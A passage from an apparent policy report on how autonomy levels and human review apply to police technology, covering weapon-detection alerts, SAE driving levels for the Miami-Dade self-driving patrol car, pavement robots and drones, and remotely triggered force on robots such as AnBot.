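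Independent information has to come from something other than the picture the software analysed. If odd lighting made a bag look like a gun to the software, a reviewer who sees only that frame sees the same odd lighting. In Chula Vista, the drone pilot who recognised a cigarette lighter had live video that the original caller lacked. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security in Charles County in southern Maryland, told The Banner that his team can usually send a principal a picture of a flagged student, find out who it is and contact the parents about a toy weapon. Unlike the software and the security team, the principal knows the students. Charles County uses this knowledge in its review, whereas in Baltimore County the principal was not part of the review.

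Charles County also sends alerts only to its security team, which prevents the kind of failure that happened at Kenwood. Stoddard says the county has had no false positives, but he also describes calls to parents about toys, so he must be using the term narrowly. Under his arrangement, a principal standing near a real gunman might be among the last to know. A system might avoid both problems by keeping the principal informed and, when an alert is cancelled, replacing the original picture with a cancellation notice instead of sending a second message.

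A reviewer can have the authority to reject an alert and still be reluctant to use it. One who sends police to a student holding a snack has followed procedure, while one who cancels an alert ten minutes before a shooting will probably lose their job and may never forgive themselves. Reviewers therefore have a reason to approve alerts when in doubt, whatever the software's record. Some experiments have found that people rely less on automated advice when they are held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Such accountability would help here only if the department counted needless armed stops as errors, as well as missed guns.

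Sellers tend to present human review as the whole safeguard. After Kenwood, Montgomery County, also in Maryland, arranged to test a rival system called VOLT AI. Its founder, Dmitry Sokolowski, said in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he did not believe such an incident would happen with his product, because a person first decides whether the threat is real. Omnilert also had a person doing that. VOLT AI's reviewers may be better or have more angles to look from, but a buyer can't tell that just from knowing the company uses reviewers.

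The same gap affects legal rules about weapons. *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) would give police robots less autonomy the more lethal their weapons are. Under these rules, an autonomous police robot could not carry a weapon meant only for killing, while a remotely piloted or semi-autonomous one working beside an officer could reasonably use deadly force. The principle is sensible, but if waiting for approval is enough to make a machine semi-autonomous, the rules would allow a robot to kill when its operator approves every suggestion and forbid it to kill if the approval step were removed, even though it would shoot the same people.

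A department could close much of this gap by testing its reviewers. Airport security already inserts artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A police force could similarly mix planted alerts into the real ones, with the dispatch stage disconnected, and record how many its reviewers approve. The planted alerts would need to include pictures of real guns as well as phones, umbrellas and snacks, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

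## SAE driving levels applied to patrol cars, pavement robots and drones

Most gun detectors and sentries stay in one place. Buyers of machines that move also want to know how much of the driving the system does and who takes over when it can't continue. The SAE levels grade driving systems by both. People who call a driverless taxi "level 4" usually mean the SAE scale. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, level 4 is a computer that suggests one course of action, so "level 4" alone in a police brochure could describe two very different machines.

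SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued the levels in 2014 in its standard J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

### The driving task and the six levels

J3016 is built around the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and using lights, horn and signals. It leaves out what SAE International calls strategic functions, such as deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by what route.

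"Object and event detection and response" covers both watching and responding. If a child runs towards the road, it includes noticing something, recognising it as a child, getting ready to brake and braking.

A system raises a car's SAE level only if it does its part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car that has it can still be at level 0. A car with conventional cruise control can also be at level 0, because the system holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front.

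In the SAE scheme, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
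|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
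| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the driver has to watch the road even though the car steers and controls its speed. At level 3 the person can stop watching but must respond to the system's requests for help, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request. At level 4 anyone in the car is a passenger and may sleep. Level 5 removes the limits on where the system works, so it can drive wherever a typically skilled person could in its region of the world.

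An SAE level applies to the driving feature in use, not to the vehicle. The same car may have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 4 feature for parking, and it is at level 0 whenever the driver switches both off.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International accepts that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. A person who falls asleep while a level 3 system is driving is still its designated fallback, and the system stays at level 3.

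### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Police often control machines from a distance. J3016 distinguishes two ways of doing this, one of which is remote driving, where a person who isn't at the vehicle's own controls does some or all of the driving or the fallback in real time. Other engineers call this teleoperation, a word SAE International avoids because people use it inconsistently. Remote driving is not driving automation, so a car that a deputy steers from a control room is at level 0, even with nobody inside.

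In remote assistance, the vehicle drives itself and a person gives it information or advice when it meets something it can't handle. For example, a level 4 vehicle may stop in front of a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to carry on. The vehicle stays at level 4 because it does all the driving.

Sending the vehicle out is a separate job, which the standard calls dispatching. One person may do all of these jobs in a single shift.

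The distinction affects how many vehicles one person can look after. A remote driver must give one vehicle constant attention, while a remote assistant can deal with several, provided that each can wait safely until the assistant is free.

### The Miami-Dade patrol car

The police machine that J3016 fits best is a patrol car meant to drive itself, which the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida introduced in October 2025. It is a Ford Explorer called PUG, for "police unmanned ground" vehicle. Policing Lab, a Miami non-profit, donated the car, and Perrone Robotics of Virginia supplied the driving system.

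The car uses lidar (which measures distances with lasers), radar, cameras and GPS to drive, according to Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026). For police work it has cameras facing in every direction, thermal imaging and a tethered drone. It sends what it records to the sheriff's real-time crime centre. Cetoute's *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (2025) lists number plate readers among the car's equipment, but Jalopnik's *Miami's New Self-Driving Police Car Can't Actually Do Any Policing* describes them as a later upgrade.

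Fox News reported the sheriff's office's claim that this was America's first "fully autonomous" patrol vehicle. Under J3016, the claim is wrong even for the car its developers hope to build, because they plan to keep it on predetermined routes in geo-fenced (digitally bounded) areas. SAE International specifically rejects "fully automated" as a description of a vehicle with such limits. It also advises against "unmanned", which is part of this vehicle's name, partly because the word doesn't distinguish a vehicle that drives itself from one with a remote driver. This vehicle also has a deputy in the driving seat.

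Sean Malinowski of Policing Lab was more careful, telling Government Fleet that driverless operation at "Level 3 and Level 4" was a long-term goal. His colleague Anthony Grubisic said in WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) that during the pilot the car would go out only in limited situations, with a trained officer behind the wheel. In a later phase, the system would fully control steering and braking, and an on-duty deputy could take over remotely.

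The car's current level is hard to state. If the officer drives by hand, the level is 0. If the system drives while the officer supervises, it could be level 2 or level 4, because J3016 classifies a feature by its intended design and treats one designed for level 4 as level 4 even during road tests with a test driver. A sheriff could therefore truthfully announce a level 4 patrol car that nobody yet trusts to drive alone. The rule makes sense for engineers because it keeps a prototype's level the same when the test driver is removed, but it isn't much help to a resident who wants to know who is driving the car outside.

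### The deputy as fallback

The later phase could be at level 3 or level 4, depending on the remote deputy's job. It is at level 3 if the car sometimes relies on the deputy to take over when something goes wrong, and at level 4 if the car can always reach a safe stop by itself and the deputy only helps it to continue. The car could also have one feature at each level. A simple test would be what the car does if it loses its connection to the deputy at the moment it needs help.

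The car's SAE level determines whether it saves any labour. Malinowski expects the car to patrol about 8,000 hours a year, at roughly a third of the cost of putting an officer in a car. By comparison, he says, an officer works 2,000 hours a year, of which he thinks only about 300 go to patrol. But at level 3, somebody has to be ready to take over throughout the 8,000 hours, which is the working time of four officers. At level 4, one deputy could look after several cars.

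Sharing one deputy between several level 3 cars would be risky. A level 3 system has to keep driving for only "several seconds" after it signals for a human to take over. In the earlier illustration of a pilot with four drones, an alert waited 68 seconds on average for the pilot to be free, and a patrol car at 25 mph covers about 760 metres in that time.

Sheridan, who helped write the 1978 scale, has criticised level 3 on related grounds. In *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) worked out the best way for a system to request that a person take over. They offer a proof that a level 3 system that uses this method should never be called simply "conditional driving automation", and they conclude that the definition is incomplete and that at least one level is missing.

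The level 3 definition assumes that the person "will respond appropriately", and its weak point is that it doesn't distinguish between cars by what they do when nobody responds. If two level 3 cars request help and get no answer, one might stop in its lane with its hazard lights on while the other stops steering, yet J3016 gives both the same level. The Sheridan–Verplank scale separates level 5 from level 6 by what the machine does when the person doesn't respond.

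The 2021 edition describes the car that stops in its lane. It calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" but leaves it outside the taxonomy, because it happens after the driving system has disengaged. The levels therefore still don't distinguish the two cars. SAE Mobility Media's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists a clearer line between levels 3 and 4 among the edition's main revisions, along with terms for remote support. A level 3 system may reach a safe stop by itself in some situations, but it becomes level 4 only if it can do so whenever necessary. This is probably the most useful sentence in the standard for a sheriff, who can ask the manufacturer whether the car meets that condition instead of relying on a vague "a deputy can take over if needed."

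### Results so far

A year after the launch, little is publicly known about how well the patrol car works. In *When the patrol car drives itself*, Cardona, a police captain in California, writes that the 12-month pilot is meant to evaluate response times, crime deterrence, officer safety and community trust, among other things, and that the car has already "demonstrated the potential benefits" of such a vehicle. But in January 2026, more than three months after the launch, the sheriff's spokeswoman told WLRN that the car was not yet active in the field and that the pilot had no end date. Neither the sheriff nor Policing Lab seems to have published any measurements since then.

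The developers' schedule makes early results unlikely. Malinowski described six months of community events, then six months to a year of testing with a safety driver in a closed area such as a park. Counting from October 2025, driverless patrols would start between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The start may be later, because in January the community events were still on hold until deputies finished their training.

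Malinowski also believes that a marked police presence can cut crime by 20–30% in the areas where the car patrols. If he is right, much of the benefit may come from the markings. Jalopnik objects that a parked police car would do the same job for much less money. The comparison is a little unfair because a moving car covers more streets, but a trial would need to include parked cars to show how much the driving adds.

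### A robot on the pavement

SAE level 4 does not fit the Knightscope K5 and similar patrol robots well, although they can drive themselves around a car park or a campus. J3016 defines a motor vehicle as a machine designed to provide conveyance on public streets, roads and highways, and a pavement robot carries no one and usually keeps off the road. The places where these robots work fit the standard better, because its concept of a road includes car parks and private campuses that are open to the public.

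The table shows what happens if someone applies the definitions anyway.

| SAE term | Meaning for a car | Meaning for a pavement robot |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and passenger | People with different roles inside the vehicle | Nobody is ever inside |
| Dynamic driving task | Steering, speed, hazards, lanes, overtaking and signalling | Steering, speed and hazards remain, but there are no lanes and few signals |
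| Minimal risk condition | A stable stop that makes a crash less likely | Easy to reach almost anywhere, though a stopped robot may block the way |
| Operational design domain | The roads, weather, speeds and times for which it is designed | The same idea, with paths, slopes and crowds added |
| Level 5 | Drives wherever a typically skilled person could | No typical driver to compare it with |

The lack of a driver's seat matters because the SAE levels describe how a person's role changes from driver to standby to passenger. When nobody is on board, people can only have remote roles.

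The fallback requirement is also much less demanding for pavement robots. Level 4 is difficult for a car because stopping in fast traffic is dangerous, so the car has to reach a safe place even when something is broken. A wheeled robot at walking pace can usually stop where it is. A simple robot that stopped whenever it met a situation it couldn't handle could therefore be classed as level 4, even if this happened twenty times a night. Stopping can still be dangerous, since a 300-pound robot on a narrow pavement could force a wheelchair user into the road, and a four-legged robot that switched itself off could fall on someone.

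The guard watching a robot's video feed spends most of the shift looking for intruders. This is the reason for having the robot, but it fits no role in SAE J3016. The guard is a remote driver when steering the robot around a skip and a remote assistant when telling it which way to go.

The part of the SAE scale that transfers best to police and security robots is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A department could use it without the levels. A buyer learns more from "works by itself on dry, level paths inside the fence" than from "level 4". For cars, SAE International requires an accurate description of a limited feature to include its domain as well as its level. It notes that level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, while a level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder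 to build. A patrol robot in a fenced car park is more like the shuttle than the car.

### Levels made for drones

Aircraft are also outside J3016, but some drone companies have adapted its levels. Drone Industry Insights, a German market research firm, publishes a scale with five levels above fully manual flight. At level 3 the drone can fly itself under certain conditions, with the pilot as fallback. At level 4 the drone doesn't need the pilot and has backup systems that keep it flying if another system fails. At level 5 it uses artificial intelligence to plan its own flights.

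Exyn Technologies, an American company whose drones map mines, uses aerial levels that follow the same pattern. At level 3, a person must be available to take over. At level 4, an operator marks out a volume of space and the drone explores it without a pilot, using only its onboard computers. Exyn announced in 2021 that it had reached level 4.

A docked drone that flies itself to an emergency call under a pilot's supervision is at level 3 on both scales if the department relies on the pilot to step in when something goes wrong. The levels match because both companies copied the SAE idea that level 3 has a human fallback.

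The Exyn and Drone Industry Insights scales can rate the same flight differently when a police drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself. Nobody can take over, and the drone finishes the flight using its own computers, which is close to Exyn's level 4. The Drone Industry Insights scale also requires backup systems for level 4, so a drone with a single flight computer would stay at level 3. Flying home along a known route is also much easier than exploring an unmapped mine, so even a 4 on Exyn's scale would overstate the police drone's abilities.

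The two scales also differ at the top from J3016, the standard they are modelled on. Drone Industry Insights includes flight planning in its level 5, while J3016 excludes the choice of route and destination at every level. Choosing its own destination would therefore count towards a drone's rating on the Drone Industry Insights scale but not under J3016.

Neither adaptation solves the problem of stopping safely. A car can wait at the roadside for hours, but a hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out. In a mine it might land on rock, but above a crowded street there may be no safe place to land, so a drone's level needs a description of where it operates even more than a car's does. The tethered drone on the Miami-Dade car avoids much of this difficulty because it can't fly away from the car. It probably needs very little piloting, so a scale based on piloting could rank it above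 a drone that flies across a city under a pilot's supervision.

### Driving without policing

Even where J3016 fits perfectly, it covers only the driving. The table compares four hypothetical patrol cars.

| Car | Who drives | What the software does apart from driving | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | System | Nothing | 4 |
| B | System | Reads number plates and alerts the control room | 4 |
| C | System | Reads number plates and chooses which car to follow | 4 |
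| D | Deputy | Reads number plates and tells the deputy which car to follow | 0 |

Cars A, B and C are at the same SAE level, although A is little more than a moving sign and C picks out suspects. Car D is at the lowest level, but if the deputy always does what the software recommends, the software influences who gets followed as much as it does in car C.

J3016 deliberately excludes this choice. Staying a safe distance behind another car is part of the dynamic driving task, but deciding which car to follow is a choice of destination, and so strategic. The exclusion matters little for a taxi, since the passenger decides where to go and nobody else is much affected, but deciding where to go and whom to follow is a large part of police work. Malinowski expects early deployments to concentrate on areas with no patrols or high property crime, especially between 2 and 3 a.m. People chose those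 priorities, but software could choose them without changing the car's level. SAE International accepts that a fleet's software may select routes and even destinations, in line with purposes the dispatcher defines.

Some police actions also look like driving. The driving task includes lighting and sounding the horn because they make a vehicle easier to notice, but when a police car flashes its lights behind a driver, the lights are an order to stop. Grubisic says the Miami-Dade car "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets". Residents can probably learn more about the car's powers from that statement than from any SAE level, because the level would stay the same if a software update gave the car those powers.

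### Critics and defenders

Complaints that the levels mislead the public predate the Miami-Dade car. In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that a typology meant to give engineers clarity now benefits developers far more than the public. According to *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), Stayton and Stilgoe object that the levels suggest automation advances along a line, replaces human tasks one for one and is better when there is more of it. The levels also largely leave out the infrastructure and surroundings that automated driving depends on.

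A sheriff's office that replaces a level 0 patrol car with a level 4 one appears to have made progress, whether or not the new car does any useful police work.

SAE International answers some of these complaints by describing the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and level 4 isn't better than level 2. It also says the levels classify features and don't set requirements or measure safety. The standard's 2021 text advises against the term "automated vehicles", because systems automate driving, not vehicles. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* likewise applies the levels to features in vehicles, not to the vehicles themselves. On this view, J3016 can't be faulted for not showing whether a patrol car chooses suspects, because it only classifies driving features.

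This is a good defence of the standard, but it doesn't help much with how people use it. Kim and colleagues point out that people still use the levels as a ranking despite the disclaimer. That is unsurprising, because the levels run from 0 to 5 and the top one is called "full". J3016 was written for experts, while drivers meet the levels in news reports and advertisements. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of the European consumers asked thought that self-driving cars were already on sale, although no manufacturer had yet launched a level 3 car in Europe. J3016 can't be solely to blame, since manufacturers choose product names and journalists choose headlines, but the result suggests that a police force shouldn't expect the public to know what "level 4" leaves out.

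Simpler labels might help. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose levels SAE International largely adopted in 2014, now uses three modes for the public. In assisted driving the driver remains responsible, in automated driving the driver must take over again when the system signals, and in autonomous driving the vehicle does everything without the driver. Kim and colleagues still think a clearly better scheme would be hard to propose. Much of their analysis is based on a three-hour workshop with seven experts, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for choosing a replacement.

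J3016 is still useful for describing a patrol car's driving automation. A contract could state the feature's level, its operational design domain and whether it ever depends on a deputy as fallback. Since the manufacturer assigns the level and no test can prove it, the department would also need records of how often people had to take over, and in what conditions. The contract would need separate clauses on number plates and on who decides which car to follow, because a level 4 rating covers neither.

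## Self-navigation with remotely operated force

A patrol car at SAE level 4 would stay at that level if a sheriff mounted a Taser on its roof and had a deputy fire it from a control room, because SAE levels cover only driving. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the driving would be at level 7 or higher and the firing at level 1. The deputy would be in the loop for the firing and at best on the loop for the driving.

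People who defend such a machine usually mention only the firing. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person decides whether the machine uses force.
2. The decision to use force is the one that matters.
3. Therefore the machine is under human control.

In 2007 iRobot, which then made the PackBot, formed an alliance with Taser International to develop a PackBot with a Taser, according to Sinclair. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* quotes an iRobot vice president as saying there was "no way" the company would let the robot use force by itself. This promise covers only the use of force, so iRobot could keep it whether an officer steered the PackBot or the robot found its own way to a suspect.

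### Dallas, where driving was aiming

Micah Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine other people in a 45-minute gun battle in Dallas on 7 July 2016. About two hours after the battle, when negotiations had broken down, the police sent their bomb-disposal robot, a Remotec F-5, into the parking garage where he had barricaded himself and detonated the explosive it carried. Joh calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

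Officers in Dallas both steered the robot and detonated its bomb, so both tasks were at level 1 and the case does not involve self-navigation. It is still useful for testing the premise that only the decision to use force matters. Where the robot stops determines how badly the blast injures the suspect and whether it reaches anyone else, so the officer who steered the robot was also aiming the weapon.

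If the robot had found its own way to Johnson and an officer had only detonated the explosive, a person would still have decided to use force, but software would have chosen the location, which determines much of the effect. The same applies to tear gas and very loud noise. With a gun or a Taser, someone has to aim the weapon after the robot arrives, so steering matters less, though it still determines what the weapon can hit.

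### Who triggers AnBot's weapon

AnBot, a Chinese patrol robot, comes closer to combining self-navigation with force triggered by a human. The National University of Defence Technology developed it with a company in Hunan province and showed it in Chongqing in April 2016. It is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs 78 kilograms. It patrols by itself at 1 km/h, can reach 18 km/h, and carries an electric riot-control device. According to the South China Morning Post's *Meet China's RoboCop* (2016), it also has a mechanical clamp for seizing people.

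Press reports mostly agree that a person triggers the electric device. Business Standard's *China unveils 1st security robot* (2016), a Press Trust of India report based on Xinhua, says the device is activated by remote control. Hong Kong Free Press (2016) quotes the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, saying the same. Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot* says that only the remote operators can fire it.

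When AnBot started work at Shenzhen airport in September 2016, Beijing Review's *First Security Robot in Service* (2016) described a robot that can use an electric riot fork "to prevent crime", without mentioning an operator. The omission is probably just loose writing, because Passenger Self Service, a trade site that covered the same deployment, reports that a human activates the device remotely. The evidence for a human trigger is good but not independent, since most of it comes from state media and the robot's developers. None of these reports explains whether the design would prevent the software from firing.

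According to IBTimes UK's *AnBot*, the software searches the robot's video for knives and guns and alerts the control room, where staff review the live picture and can then use the electric device. AnBot therefore combines self-navigation with the detect-and-confirm arrangement of a sentry system, and it has the same risk of automation bias. Popular Science reports that the robot also decides where to patrol, which affects whom it meets.

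Human control also does not reassure everyone. Frances Eve of China Human Rights Defenders, a campaign group, warned the South China Morning Post that such robots "ultimately are controlled by human operators". She feared that the authorities would use them against ethnic, religious or political groups. The newspaper also raised the possibility that officers on the scene might refuse an order that troubled them. A remote operator can refuse too, but a government needs fewer willing operators than it would need officers in the street. Knowing that a person controls the weapon helps establish who is responsible for its use, but not whether the use is justified.

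The 2016 reports describe AnBot's capabilities but no occasion when it used force. Business Standard (2016) compared the airport robots' role at that time to that of a mobile security camera.

### Armed drones in 2025 and 2026

No police force seems to have publicly fielded a machine that steers itself and carries a weapon under human control in the past two years, but some police drones already navigate themselves. In January 2026, police in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, adopted a surveillance drone with a 16-foot wingspan. According to BGR's *A New Police Drone From Lockheed Martin Is Out*, the aircraft can navigate by itself while pilots operate its cameras, and the department's model is not meant to carry or drop anything. In Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that software increasingly flies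 the drone, though there is often a person "to manage the feed". A department that armed such a drone and had a person control the weapon would have the combination.

In July, Gault (2026) reported in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* on a New Orleans police policy that would permit armed drones. There is no public evidence that the department has armed one. In August, the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone operations (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026).

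Companies can also supply both parts. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-equipped drone in 2022 as a response to mass shootings and then paused development, though Isaacs and colleagues report that it kept the idea open. In November 2026, Axon became the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the US and Canada in a $1.2 billion deal, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026). One company now sells American police both Tasers and drones that can fly themselves, though the deal doesn't show that Axon plans to arm these drones.

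### What movement settles before the trigger

A robot's movement affects the use of force in at least four ways, beyond getting the robot to the scene, so the decision to use force is not all that matters.

A drone's distance from a suspect determines which of its weapons are usable. Sinclair imagines an officer who arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a drone from the boot of her car. An officer at the station watches the video and can use any tools on board, while the drone always keeps "the optimal distance from its human partner" by itself. That distance isn't necessarily the best one for using force against the suspect. If the software keeps the drone too far away for its stun weapon, the remote officer may have only a deadlier option or none.

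The robot's angle of approach determines who is standing behind the suspect and whether the camera shows what is in his hand. A robot that reaches an armed man in 20 seconds may also start a confrontation before a negotiator has said anything.

A robot's movement can also create the need for force. For example, a patrol robot might approach a frightened man with a knife and stop in the only doorway because the floor there is flat and clear of obstacles. If he runs at the robot, the remote officer sees a man with a knife charging the camera and has to remember that he is attacking a machine. Under the American standard that Sinclair sets out, police may use deadly force against someone who threatens the safety of officers or the community. A threat to a robot doesn't meet that standard, but on a screen it may look much the same as a threat to a person.

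American courts have faced a similar question about officers' own movements. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer in Texas had stepped onto the sill of a car as it began to move and shot the driver about two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and required judges to consider the events leading up to a shot. It left open how to treat an officer who creates the danger himself. A judge applying the decision to a robot case would have to consider how the robot came to be in the doorway, even if the officer's decision to fire was reasonable at that moment.

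### Deciding from the machine's cameras

As far as anyone can tell, a person decides whether AnBot uses force. But that person bases the decision on what the robot's cameras show.

Sinclair notes that an officer on the scene can use all five senses, while a remote operator is limited to sight and hearing. He thinks courts may accept this limitation because a robot's cameras and microphones can be sharper than a person's eyes and ears. This is plausible, since a drone's camera in Chula Vista showed that a reported gun was a cigarette lighter. But there the pilot could move the drone to get a better look. When software positions the robot, it also determines what the operator can see, and an operator with a clear picture of the suspect's left side may not realise that the right hand is out of view.

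The operator also sees the video late. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. The table shows how far people and the robot would move in this time. An officer on the scene also needs a second to react, so only the movement in the last column is due to remote operation.

| What is moving | Distance in 1.5 seconds | Part due to the connection |
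|---|---|---|
| A person walking at 1.4 metres per second | 2.1 m | 0.7 m |
| A person running, or AnBot at top speed (5 metres per second) | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
| AnBot at patrol speed | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

A half-second delay hardly matters when force is used against someone standing still, but it matters a great deal if a bystander is running past. The delays are hypothetical. A good local connection could be faster, and a poor one several times slower.

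Self-navigation makes the delay harder to allow for. An operator who is steering the robot knows when it is about to turn and can expect the picture to swing, but one who isn't steering finds out only when the picture moves. A department could reduce the problem by requiring the robot to stop before anyone can fire its weapon, but it would then give up self-navigation when the weapon is needed.

Sinclair suggests that courts judging whether remote force was reasonable could look at the quality of the sensors and the delay compared with the best available technology. Courts could also consider how much the operator coordinated with officers on the scene and communicated with the suspect. These criteria are based on the assumption that the operator's information limits how good the decision can be.

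### Two machines with the same score

A thought experiment shows what an overall level leaves out. Machine A drives itself, and an officer aims and fires its weapon remotely. An officer drives Machine B and picks a target on the screen, and the software then aims and fires when the officer gives the command. The table rates three tasks on the Sheridan–Verplank scale and adds the results from the other two schemes, treating both machines as road vehicles.

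| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 9 | 1 |
| Aiming | 1 | 9 |
| Deciding to fire | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Human's position for the decision to fire | In the loop | In the loop |
| SAE level | 4 | 0 |

A and B have the same average and the same loop position. Their SAE levels differ, but would lead most readers to think that A is the more autonomous weapon, even though B's software determines where the shot lands.

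Suppose both machines face a man with a knife in a car park while a woman loads her shopping nearby. Machine A stops where the woman is directly behind the man, but its officer may see her on the screen and hold fire. Machine B's officer parks it with a clear line to the man and gives the command. The man then steps sideways and the software follows him, which puts the woman in the line of fire after the officer has made the last human decision.

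Machine A's software makes its mistakes before the person's final decision, so the person has a chance to catch them. Machine B's software can make mistakes after that decision, when nobody can catch them. This is a reason to worry more about B. It also suggests that A needs a way for the officer to take over the steering, and that B needs a way to cancel the command before the shot.

But B may still be the safer machine in practice. Its software detects the man's movement without waiting for a connection, so it could miss less often than an officer who aims from a delayed picture. The turrets in Hebron work roughly like B but are fixed in place, and their supporters defend them partly by saying they are accurate. The officer also can't always see when A has made a mistake. If A stops where a parked van hides the woman from its camera, the officer will fire without knowing she is there.

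The comparison also depends on the weapon. If both machines carried explosives, as the robot in Dallas did, there would be nothing to aim, and the force would land wherever the machine was. Their roles would then be reversed, because A's software and B's officer would choose the location.

A police department would therefore have to test the machines differently. For A, it could send the robot to find role players in a building and record where it stopped, what its cameras missed and how often it blocked someone's way out. For B, it could use a harmless marker and count how often the robot hit the wrong person after a correct command.

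### The Red Cross's critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, focuses on two functions of a weapon instead of assigning it an overall level of autonomy. It calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" and regards a weapon as autonomous if it does both without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing a target. Attacking covers using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. In 2021 the organisation urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

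Driving is not a critical function, so by this test neither AnBot nor machine A is an autonomous weapon. Machine B isn't one either, since the officer chooses the target and orders the attack. The test has two advantages: it doesn't class a robot as a "killer robot" just for steering itself, and it directs attention to the software that could do the most harm.

Navigation and selection overlap, however, because tracking is part of selecting a target. Fresno's drones can lock onto vehicles of interest, according to Fenley. If an armed drone did the same with a person, its navigation software would be carrying out part of a critical function. The drone wouldn't be an autonomous weapon, because an officer would still have to choose the person and order the attack, but more than its flying would be automatic.

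The Red Cross's approach also suits war better than policing. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even if the fighters are doing nothing threatening. Police may use force only because of what someone is doing, and a robot moving toward someone can change what that person does. No one could lawfully use force against the man in the doorway until the robot blocked his way. Positioning a machine near a person therefore probably belongs closer to the critical functions for police than for armies.

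### Less autonomy for deadlier weapons

Sinclair's rule of less autonomy for deadlier robots is written specifically for American police. He applies this inverse relationship to three categories of robot.

| Category | Who moves the robot | Who decides on force | Force he would allow beside a human officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Operator | Operator | Up to deadly force |
| Semi-autonomous | Operator and software share the work | Operator | Up to deadly force |
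| Fully autonomous | Software | Software | Only weapons intended to be less lethal |

Sinclair writes that the "real decision point" between person and robot comes when the robot would use armed force. The inverse relationship therefore has only one step, at that point. He would allow a robot that steers itself no less force than a hand-steered one, as long as a person still decides to use it. The Dallas robot, machine A and machine B all fall on the same side of that step. Sinclair has in effect built the second premise of the usual argument into his categories.

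His other rules make up for some of this. Robots on tactical patrol, his term for street-level police work, should go out only with human partners. They may work separately on limited jobs, such as analysing a crime scene, with a person supervising on the spot. He would also ban high-flying aircraft that watch a whole city from using any force. Under these rules AnBot couldn't patrol an airport alone with its electric device, whoever controlled the trigger. The partner rule is mainly about community trust, but it also puts someone on the scene who can see behind the van and tell the operator about the woman with the shopping.

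Sinclair argues that a fully autonomous robot working with an officer could decide by itself to use a Taser or pepper spray, provided that it did so predictably. He starts from the military lawyer Alan Schuller's principle that nobody may "functionally" delegate the decision to kill to a computer, and argues that weapons not designed to kill satisfy it. He suggests programming the robot to do nothing unless every condition for force is met, and letting the officer interrupt it. He acknowledges that people have died after police used Tasers on them, and that courts tend to dislike drawing a line between lethal and less lethal force. He also assumes future robots that can sense and judge about as well as a patrol officer, which no robot on the market has demonstrated.

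Sinclair would also apply strict civil liability, which requires no proof of fault, to lethal errors by autonomous robots. This wouldn't cover Machine A, because an officer fires its weapon. If its software cornered a man and the officer then shot him, his family would have to prove that somebody had acted unreasonably, and the officer and the manufacturer could each blame the other.

### A moratorium on robotic force

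The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that Friedman founded, proposes a moratorium on all police use of force through robots. Agencies could not equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person, use a robot in a way reasonably likely to cause death or injury, or use one to threaten a person physically.

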